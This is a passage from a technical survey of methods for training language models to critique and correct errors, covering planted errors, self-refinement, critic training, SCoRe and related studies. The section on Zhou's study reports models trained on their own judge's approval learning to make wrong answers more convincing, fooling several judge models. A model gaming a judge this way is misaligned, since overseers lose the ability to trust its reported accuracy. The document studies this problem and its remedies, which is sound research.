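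| Method | Where the flawed text comes from | Who or what says it is flawed | What checks the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | A corruption of a sound text | The record of the change | The record, but only for the planted flaw |
| Constitutional AI | The model's own answers | The same model, guided by a principle | Nothing |
| Human-written critiques (CnR) | Answers by weaker models and people | An annotator | A second annotator |
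| Prompted self-refinement | The model's own answers | The same model | Nothing |
| Critics rewarded for better revisions | Answers by the model that will revise them | The critic | Tests or a judge model, applied to the revision |

The last row covers two different kinds of check. For code, a critic can earn a reward when the revised program passes tests, while in RCO the reward depends on another model's judgment. With either check, a false critique can earn a reward if the reviser ignores it and happens to fix something else.

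### Asking for the worse answer

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) falls between methods that plant errors and methods that use written principles. Introduced in 2023, it gives a model two versions of the same prompt, one that encourages a desired quality and one that encourages its opposite. For example, one version might ask for a considerate reply to an angry customer and the other for an inconsiderate one. RLCD labels the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, then uses these pairs to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

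RLCD labels answers by how they were made, as synthetic corruption does, so no judge has to compare them. It specifies the flaw with a short description, much like a principle in constitutional AI, so it can produce rude or irresponsible answers, which shuffling sentences would never produce.

The label saying which answer is better is less certain than the label on a checked corruption. A model with strong safety training may answer considerately despite the contrary prompt, and the two answers may then be equally good. Because the model writes both answers from scratch, there is also no original to restore and no record of where the flaw is. The contrary prompt may also produce exaggerated flaws, and a model that learns from openly insulting replies may not learn to recognise a polite reply that misleads the customer.

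### A certain label or a wider reach

The main argument for planting errors is that the trainer knows what the flaw is even if the model can't find it. A model that can't see that a story contradicts itself can still train on a contradiction that someone else planted. In constitutional AI, a flaw that the model overlooks can pass into the revised answer and then into the training data. With a record of the planted flaws, the trainer can also see which ones a critic misses.

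One argument for using principles is that many important flaws are hard to produce by editing a sound text. An answer can mislead through its emphasis even though each sentence is true, and it can be harmful because of who is asking. Someone can describe these flaws in a sentence without being able to write a rule that creates them. A principle also applies directly to the model's outputs, so the training texts contain the model's own errors.

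Language models have narrowed this difference because they can plant errors that no fixed rule could create, including flaws in reasoning about safety. But someone still has to decide whether the edited answer is worse, and for ethical flaws that depends on a standard. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar trade-off, in which clear rules make violations easier to identify but can lead to bad outcomes in situations nobody anticipated. One of its examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics.

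A corruption program could follow that rule by deleting the recommendation from good answers, and the record would correctly show what it deleted. But the shorter answer might be better for someone who only wanted to talk about a bad day, in which case the label would be wrong.

Principles can also lead to wrong labels because they can be vague or incomplete. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles fairly informally. They found that using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores, though they expected it to make the revisions more varied.

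In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a model revise its own written criteria. The model looks for recurring failures in its answers and rewords criteria that don't cover them. A program with fixed rules then accepts or rejects each edit. The model sees the criteria alongside the preference pairs during DPO but not during testing. To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers continued training with either the old or the new wording. The new wording improved results on some tests and worsened them on others, even though the model had based its edit partly on feedback from the same test questions.

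### How far to trust a model's own judgement

Constitutional AI depends on a model's ability to recognise harm, and Bai and colleagues tested this before relying on it. They used 438 pairs of answers in which they had already judged one answer to be more helpful, honest or harmless. Large models that reasoned in writing were nearly as accurate as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. This is good evidence that models can compare two answers to a sensitive question, but much weaker evidence that they can find an error in a calculation.

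The older evidence on reasoning is less favourable. Kamoi and colleagues judged prompting alone negatively, partly because revision failed to improve answers or made them worse in studies of arithmetic, planning, coding and factual questions. Some apparent successes came from unfair comparisons. Self-Refine, for example, used weak prompts for the first answers, which made those answers easy to improve. Other methods used the correct answers to decide when to revise, which is impossible in ordinary use.

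Kamoi and colleagues did find exceptions. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. It also worked through prompting alone on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers had several parts the model could check separately.

Later studies report better results for self-refinement in open-ended writing. In tests by Yu and colleagues, models revised their answers without a separate critic, and GPT-4 chose the revised answers 72.6% of the time. The models were from the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families, so the result was not due to newer models being more capable. Revision may help more when a text can be improved in many ways than when it is either right or wrong. GPT-4 may also have chosen some revisions because they sounded better.

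That second possibility becomes serious when a model's approval serves as the reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school word problems, judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, and train with DPO to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. He also compared every final answer with the correct one, but did not show the result to the judge or use it in training.

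On the full test set, the judge's acceptance rate for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou then used the original judge on both sets of answers to find out whether the judge had become more lenient or the errors more convincing. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Since the judge was the same, the errors must have become more convincing. When correct answers earned the reward instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated.

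Other judges were also more easily fooled after the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the full test set, so the first row differs slightly from the subset result. Requiring three judges to agree helped but didn't solve the problem.

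Zhou made the models answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. The amount by which a judge overstates accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

where a is the share of correct answers, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − a. If f is 90% and m is 5%, the gap is 71 percentage points when 20% of the answers are correct, but only 4.5 points when 90% are correct.

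When Zhou let the models reason in full, they answered 76% to 88% of the questions correctly before training, and the gap fell to between 9 and 13 points. The gap shrank mainly because the models made fewer errors. In one such run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

The remedy was to have the judge produce its own answer first. When told to recompute the solution while checking a proposed answer, the judge still accepted about 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. This works for problems with a single correct answer, but not for stories, because a good story about Mara can differ completely from the one the judge writes.

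Training a judge on planted errors would not remove the risk either. Its training labels would be reliable because the errors were planted deliberately, but its scores for new answers would still be a model's judgement. A generator trained to raise those scores could learn to make errors that the judge had never learned to recognise.

### Testing whether a critique matters

A revision can be better than the original even if the critique was useless, because the model gets a second attempt. Bai and colleagues tested this by having models revise their answers with and without writing a critique first. Critiques helped small models write less harmful revisions but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. Bai and colleagues kept the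 critiques partly because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful if a model can write a good revision after an inaccurate critique.

Two other comparisons also found small effects. In tests by Yu and colleagues, revisions based on critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat did slightly worse (70.8%) than revisions without critiques (72.6%). Jin and colleagues trained one model to write a critique before revising and another to revise directly. Human judges preferred the critiquing model's answers in 54% of comparisons, a lead that could be due to chance with 486 prompts. GPT-4 preferred them in 56.9%.

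Leaving out the critique shows whether it helps, but not why. It might help by pointing to a real weakness, or only by encouraging the model to make larger changes. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by having Qwen3-8B revise the same first answers to writing tasks under four conditions that differed only in the feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored by a model.

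| Feedback | What the condition measures | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The value of a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | The added effect of general advice | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's comments on another answer | The effect of a critique's form and style | +0.55 |
| Trained critic's comments on this answer | The effect of comments that fit the text | +2.78 |

Only the matching critique did much better than a second attempt without feedback. It beat the generic critique by 1.77 points, so nearly two thirds of the total gain of 2.78 points depended on comments about the particular answer. The rest would probably have happened anyway, so reporting only the total gain would overstate the critic's effect.

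The model did worse with shuffled critiques than with no feedback, which suggests that it tried to follow advice that didn't fit. It scored 2.23 points higher with matching critiques than with shuffled ones, but part of that difference is harm done by the irrelevant advice, so shuffled critiques are a poor baseline by themselves.

Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without special training as a critic, raised the score by 1.49 points, only about half a point more than generic advice. In a separate comparison of small and large critics, a judge rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but the revising model didn't follow them more closely or improve much more on average. Larger revising models did make better use of the same critiques.

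Kim and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter critic with a judge that reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision. The judge checks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This is stricter than RCO's reward, which counts any improvement. A critic rewarded only for better revisions raised the score by 2.11 points, and one rewarded only for critiques that looked good raised it by 1.90.

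Models produced all these scores, so Zhou's warning applies here too. Kim and colleagues reduce the concern with a small human evaluation. They trained a model with DPO, using the trained critic's revisions as the chosen answers, and people compared its writing with the original model's on 50 prompts. People preferred the DPO-trained model's writing on 42 prompts and the original's on 3. This supports the method as a whole, but people didn't judge the revisions in the four conditions.

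The four conditions also measure only whether a critique is useful, and a critique can be useful by suggesting a good addition even if it misdescribes the text's flaws. A planted error would allow a stricter test, with a fifth condition in which the critique is specific to the text but blames the wrong sentence. For the Mara passage in which the guard turns her away, one reviser would read that the refusal conflicts with her having the keys, and another would read that her front door should not be locked. If both revisers let her into the office equally often, they found the error without the critique's help.

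## Whether models trained on planted errors correct their own

Most of the evidence that training on planted errors helps with natural ones comes from models working on text they didn't write. CriticGPT looked for bugs in ChatGPT's code, with less success on natural bugs than on planted ones, and FAVA edited biographies written by other models. Checking its own work is harder for a model because the same network that made the mistake has to notice it.

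*Self-Correction Bench* found that models correct an error less often in their own reply than when the same error is in the user's message, a gap Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models could correct these errors but didn't. Because Tsui planted all the errors, the benchmark doesn't show whether an error is harder to correct when the model itself produced it.

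### A direct test with small models

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, applied a training method from self-driving cars to language-model reasoning. A network trained only on good driving can slowly drift out of its lane because it hasn't been trained to return to the centre. One team solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the network to steer back.

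They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B) and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They fine-tuned two versions of each model for each task. The clean version learned only from correct worked solutions. For the error-trained version, 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors at random steps. Each error replaced one correct step with three:

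1. A wrong step, such as "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252"
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. The original step, with the correct sum of 96252

They masked the loss on the step containing the error, as Diab did in *Reviser*, so the model learned to write only the second and third steps.

Wu and colleagues tried to make the errors realistic. They read through the multiplication mistakes of fine-tuned models and wrote rules that imitate them, such as adding or dropping a carry or changing one or two digits. In Sudoku, half the planted errors were invalid moves and half filled a cell too early, when several numbers were still possible.

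They then checked how well the rules for planting multiplication errors matched real mistakes. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each clean version, cut each one off just before its first error, and drew 10,000 planted errors for the next step. The draws included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, a single draw had more than a 15% chance of reproducing the exact error.

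In the main test, each error-trained model had to continue a partial solution that ended in an error. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The errors were either planted or taken from solutions by the clean version of the same model.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Clean version's errors |
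|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

Final answers improved little. On 1,000 new problems, the error-trained versions gained less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. Qwen had little room to improve in multiplication because its clean version already solved 92% of the problems. Llama's clean version solved 2% and may have lacked the skill to redo a failed step.

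Better correction can't easily explain Qwen's gain in Sudoku. A model that recognises 8% of first errors can use correction to solve at most about 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise fail. That is less than the gain, even if it would otherwise fail every puzzle. The training may instead have helped Qwen avoid errors, or Qwen may recognise its own errors more often than the clean version's errors.

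Qwen also repeated the same wrong step in a quarter of the multiplication cases where it failed to correct an error. This doesn't fit Wu and colleagues' later statement that models which recognise an error without correcting it almost always repeat it. Qwen failed to correct 60% of the errors, so it repeated 15%. It recognised but didn't correct 38%, so repetition can account for at most two-fifths of those cases. Sampling with more randomness, which might have reduced the repetition, hardly changed the correction rates.

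The study covers only very small models and two narrow tasks, and the errors in the test came from a sibling of the tested model. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the steepest fall, in Sudoku, may partly reflect errors that their rules didn't cover. The Sudoku test also appears to count a premature move as an error even when the number is right, though a model can safely ignore such a move. They suggest their results help explain why on-policy reinforcement learning works so well, but they didn't run any reinforcement learning for comparison.

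### Why covering the errors is not enough

The coverage check stopped each solution at the step where the model had gone wrong and tested whether the rules could produce the same error there. In training, though, the program planted errors at random steps, so a planted error can have the same form as one of the model's own errors but appear at a step where the model would not make it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of the steps in a solution are easy and the model gets them right 99% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and it gets them right 40% of the time. Suppose also that it recognises every error and retries the step, and that the second try is independent of the first.

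If a program plants errors uniformly, 90% of them are on easy steps, and the retry succeeds with a probability of

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.93

The model's own errors are distributed differently. In 1,000 steps, it makes 9 errors on the 900 easy steps and 60 on the 100 hard ones, so 87% of its errors are on hard steps. The retry then succeeds with a probability of

(9 × 0.99 + 60 × 0.40) / 69 = 0.48

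The success rate falls by almost half, even if the planted errors include every mistake the model could make. More generally, let p be the probability of getting a step right, which varies from step to step. A retry succeeds with probability E[p] after a uniformly planted error, where E[p] is the average of p over all steps. After an own error, the probability is

E[p] − Var(p) / (1 − E[p])

where Var(p) is the variance of p. The two are equal only when all steps are equally hard. At a given average accuracy, the loss grows as difficulty becomes more uneven.

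Qwen's multiplication results follow a similar pattern. It corrected 99% of the planted errors it recognised, but only about half (40 of 78) of the clean version's errors that it recognised. The example assumes perfect recognition, so it doesn't explain why Qwen recognised fewer errors. It does suggest that planting more errors on hard steps might help. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing the steps and found no improvement.

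In practice, a model's retries are also not independent of its first attempt, which makes its own errors even harder to correct. Wu and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, so a model will write the same wrong step again unless the words "Ah! I made a mistake" change its probabilities. This may also be why it detects fewer of its own errors than planted ones, since only a planted error, such as the sum 106252, differs from what the model predicted. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to calculate a step and to check it without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

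An error in the context can also make a model more likely to repeat it, whether the model or the user made it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions, and then asked the question again. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% after wrong replies and 39% after wrong suggestions.

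They also tested seven smaller open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. After a random wrong option had appeared five times as the model's earlier answer, it made up 65% to 94% of the model's wrong choices, depending on the model. An even spread would have been a third. How reliably a model solved a problem on its own did little to predict whether it would resist the wrong answer. The difficulty of the step is therefore only part of the explanation, because a model that has just written a wrong step also has to overcome that step's influence.

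### Own errors that have gone out of date

Training on a model's real errors instead of planted ones doesn't solve the problem if the training set stays fixed. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues showed this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of competition mathematics problems. The model answered each problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. Before any training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

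Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs consisting of one of its own wrong answers and a right answer to the same problem. Its second attempts then scored 1.8 points higher than its first, mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting its current first attempts. The errors in the training data had come from the model before fine-tuning changed it.

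Their results on code show an even clearer difference between repairing another model's errors and correcting one's own. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing wrong programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the same fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Without this training, revision had raised the model's accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%. A test on a fixed set of faulty texts can therefore show a large gain while self-correction gets worse.

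The fine-tuned models also tended not to change their answers. Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, so that the model would learn not to change a right answer. The resulting model scored 55.0% on both attempts. It corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

On-policy training didn't prevent this collapse. When reinforcement learning rewarded the second attempt, both attempts improved together, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct errors.

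Their solution, SCoRe, makes that strategy less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for the second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. The first attempts continue to contain errors, so the model has to correct them to earn more.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant that is ideally greater than 1.

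With α = 2, the totals are as follows:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

As written, this formula gives a higher reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. But first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so there is no sign that the model learned to answer wrongly at first so that it could then correct itself.

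Second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%, 4.4 points higher than on the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between this gain and the original loss of 11.2 points. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The evidence for repair is stronger in code, where SCoRe raised the share of problems that the model corrected on its second attempt from 7.9% to 15.2%. Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts in mathematics, which halved to 2.2 points without the first stage and fell to 2.6 without the bonus.

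*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied SCoRe to DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy again rose between the first answer and the second, but only modestly, by 1.3 and 2.7 points respectively.

### Where planted errors helped

Planted errors seem to work better when they are introduced early, during pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions contained wrong steps, each followed immediately by its correction. These models solved more problems in a single pass, without a prompt to check their work, than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. Fine-tuning only a small number of added weights on the same kind of data didn't give the same benefit to a model pretrained without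 errors.

Among the studies with positive results, this one is closest to the experiments by Wu and colleagues, since both put a wrong step and its correction into the model's own solution. The stage of training may explain the different outcomes. A model that learns a task from solutions with corrections can learn to solve and correct together, whereas Wu and colleagues had to add correction to models that had already finished training. The differences in tasks and models may also have contributed.

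Nam and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train three models on multiple-choice questions, inserting random wrong options into the conversation as earlier replies or user suggestions. They rewarded correct final answers but didn't show the models how to recognise or correct an error, so the models could learn any way of dealing with the wrong option that worked. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. It shows average accuracy over six tests of logical and social reasoning, all with wrong answers in the conversation.

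| Model | Three wrong replies: ordinary training | With planted errors | Wrong user suggestion: ordinary training | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 53% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 55% | 26% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 62% | 52% | 61% |

Nam and colleagues report average relative improvements of 43% after wrong replies and 60% after wrong suggestions. The gains extended to tests the models hadn't trained on, though Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, improved only in social reasoning and not on the logic tests. Some of Qwen2.5-3B's gain arose because ordinary training had reduced its accuracy on science questions with a wrong user suggestion from 72% to 14%.

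Using planted errors in DPO also produced relative gains of about a third over ordinary DPO. But Nam and colleagues warn that their training doesn't necessarily make a model better at correcting itself over several attempts. It helps a model give the answer it would have given without the misleading context. If the model couldn't solve the problem to begin with, ignoring the wrong answer won't help it do so. This matches the retry example, in which most of the model's own errors are on steps it usually gets wrong.

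The studies therefore differ in three ways at once:

| Study | Stage and objective | Errors in training | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuning to imitate a correction | Planted by rule in the model's own working | Made by a sibling model |
| Ye and colleagues | Pretraining on wrong steps and their corrections | Planted in worked solutions | Any that the model makes while solving |
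| Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning to imitate a right answer | The model's own, collected earlier | The model's own, current |
| Nam and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for a right answer | Random wrong options in the conversation | Planted in the same way |

Self-play SWE-RL also had positive results, though the errors in its tests were made by programmers, not the model. Together, these studies make it unlikely that planted errors are inherently useless. The weakest results came from training models to imitate prepared corrections after general training. None of the studies trained the same model with the same objective on both planted errors and its own current errors, so they can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the errors themselves.

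### Training on the model's current errors

One way to avoid stale errors is to have the model produce new ones throughout training. Break-It-Fix-It replaced random errors with real ones, but its collection of broken code came from programmers and never changed.

Bao and colleagues first checked whether critics go out of date. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds on critiques of model-written solutions, then had the critic from each round judge the solutions from every round. The table shows the critics' accuracy in percent.

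| Critic | Round 1 solutions | Round 2 solutions | Round 3 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Round 2 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Round 3 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The critics from rounds 2 and 3 did best on solutions from the round before their own, which Bao and colleagues attribute to distribution shift. But all three critics did worse on round 3 solutions than on round 2 solutions, by 5.2, 6.9 and 7.7 points. Most of the round 3 critic's drop may therefore have come from the solutions being harder to judge, perhaps because a better solver makes subtler errors.

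The SCOP method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems, criticise its solutions and correct them, all at the same time. The model writes a solution, several critiques of it, and several corrections in response to each critique. A right solution earns 1, and a right correction earns 1 plus a bonus. A critique's reward is the fraction of its corrections that are right, minus 1 if a set of rules detects an invented claim. A program checks the final answers against known ones, so the model can't raise its reward by making errors more convincing, as Zhou's models did when a language model judged them. A critique can still earn a high reward without finding an error, because the solution may already have been right.

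After SCOP training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.3% of the problems on a mathematics test at first and 76.6% after correcting itself. It changed 11.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 6.4% from right to wrong. The version trained with SCoRe started slightly higher, at 72.1%, and reached 74.8%. The exact size of SCOP's lead is unclear because Bao and colleagues elsewhere report its final score as 78.6%, apparently on the same test, but give the same scores for the competing methods.

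They also compared training on new solutions with training on a fixed set of the model's solutions. Test accuracy rose and then declined with the fixed set, but rose and then levelled off with new solutions. This is better evidence than the table of critics for training on current errors, because the base model and the rewards were the same. However, training on the fixed set also stopped the model from practising problem-solving, which could account for part of the decline.

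Reinforcement learning on new attempts can still fail to use the errors it produces. The SWE-growth experiments showed that a model trained by comparing several attempts at the same problem learns nothing when all of them fail. In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned failed attempts into new training problems. Their models complete tasks by calling tools, such as a program that moves files. After an error message, small models often repeat the same invalid call. On a benchmark of such tasks, Qwen3-8B eventually succeeded after about 20% of errors, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so after more than 50%.

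Fission-GRPO extends GRPO, a common method of this kind:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, and ordinary GRPO reinforces the better ones.
2. A program picks out the failed calls. For a badly formatted call, it adds a standard error message. For a wrong call in a valid format, another model writes a realistic message.
3. The failed call and the message become part of the conversation, and the model makes several new attempts from there. GRPO again reinforces the better ones.

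The program uses the most recent failures first, so that the model practises on errors it still makes. The table shows overall accuracy on the benchmark. In the third column, the model received the same general instruction for every failure, which was to check its format, function and parameters.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Fission, general message | Fission, specific messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
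| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 37.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

Most of the total improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which had already raised the largest model from 28.8%. Practice on failed calls added about one point with the general message and another 2.8 points with specific ones. Most of that gain came from recovery, which succeeded 5.7 points more often, while success without any error rose by 1.8 points. More computation doesn't explain the advantage, because it remained when both methods had the same number of training updates, at 46.8% against 41.8% in one comparison.

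The specific messages may give more help than Zhang and colleagues intended. The model that writes them is given the correct call and instructed not to reveal it. Two people judged 96% of a sample of 100 messages free of such leaks. Yet one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message includes the correction itself, that a parameter "expects value OPEN". Real tools often return messages like this, so the practice may still be realistic. But it trains a model to act on a report of an error, and a model that reviews its own essay or proof receives no such report. Zhang and colleagues also didn't apply the same training to a fixed set of planted errors, which would have shown how much the current errors contributed.

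### Finding the error before correcting it

Without an error message, something else has to show the model where its reasoning went wrong. On-policy self-distillation tries to get this information from a correct solution. The model first solves a problem as the student. The same model then acts as the teacher, reading the correct solution and calculating how probable it finds each of the student's tokens. For a token yₜ, the signal is

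Δₜ = log p(yₜ | problem, correct solution, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens)

If the correct solution lowers the probability of a wrong token from 0.6 to 0.2, the signal is −1.10, and training makes the token less likely. The method uses the model's own errors and can, in principle, identify the wrong words.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the signal appears at the errors. They marked the errors in wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and compared the change in the teacher's predictions just after the first error with the change after sound sentences in the same solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations, depending on the task, so the errors had little effect on the teacher's predictions even though it was given the correct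 solution.

The proposed explanation is that finding an error requires comparing two lines of reasoning, and calculating token probabilities doesn't make that comparison. A critic therefore read both solutions first and wrote down the errors, quoting the wrong sentence and explaining the mistake. When the teacher read a critique by GPT-5.2 instead of the correct solution, the difference at the errors rose to between 0.75 and 0.99 standard deviations. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model's critiques of its own solutions, the difference was only 0.16 to 0.25.

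The small model's critiques were often poor. It quoted a passage close to a real error in 18% to 21% of the solutions, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. In one puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, it listed five "errors" in its own solution, described several as correct, and then copied the reference answer.

The quote mainly determined where the teacher's predictions changed, and the explanation did more to lower the probability of the wrong words. Some of that probability moved to words that begin a correction, such as "Wait" and "But". In the logic puzzles, one of these became the teacher's most probable next word at 24% of the positions after an error, compared with 8% after sound sentences. With the correct solution in place of a critique, the figure was 5% in both cases. Wu and colleagues had taught their models to write a fixed phrase after planted errors, whereas here similar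 words became more probable after the model's own errors.

Maniparambil and colleagues then trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps. They tested it on larger puzzles of the same kind.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation with correct solutions | 56.7% |
| The same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |
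| The same, with the model's own critiques | 59.3% |

The model's own critiques improved self-distillation about two-thirds as much as GPT-5 mini's did, and they took up only about 6% of the time for each training step. Self-distillation with correct solutions improved on GRPO by nearly as much as the critiques did, which is surprising if its signal really contains so little information about errors. It may help in a way that doesn't depend on locating them.

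These experiments are small, and they measure whether the model solves new puzzles, not whether it repairs a wrong solution. In a test closer to repair, a 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, criticised its own failed solutions to hard mathematics problems, then read each critique and resumed the solution from the first sentence it had flagged. On 19 problems that the model had failed in all eight earlier attempts, 9.3% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3% when it resumed from a fixed point and read only a general instruction to correct its reasoning. Because both the starting point and the instruction differed, the critique's content may not explain the whole gain. Maniparambil and colleagues also acknowledge that the critic in all these experiments could read the correct solution, which a model checking its own work in ordinary use doesn't have.
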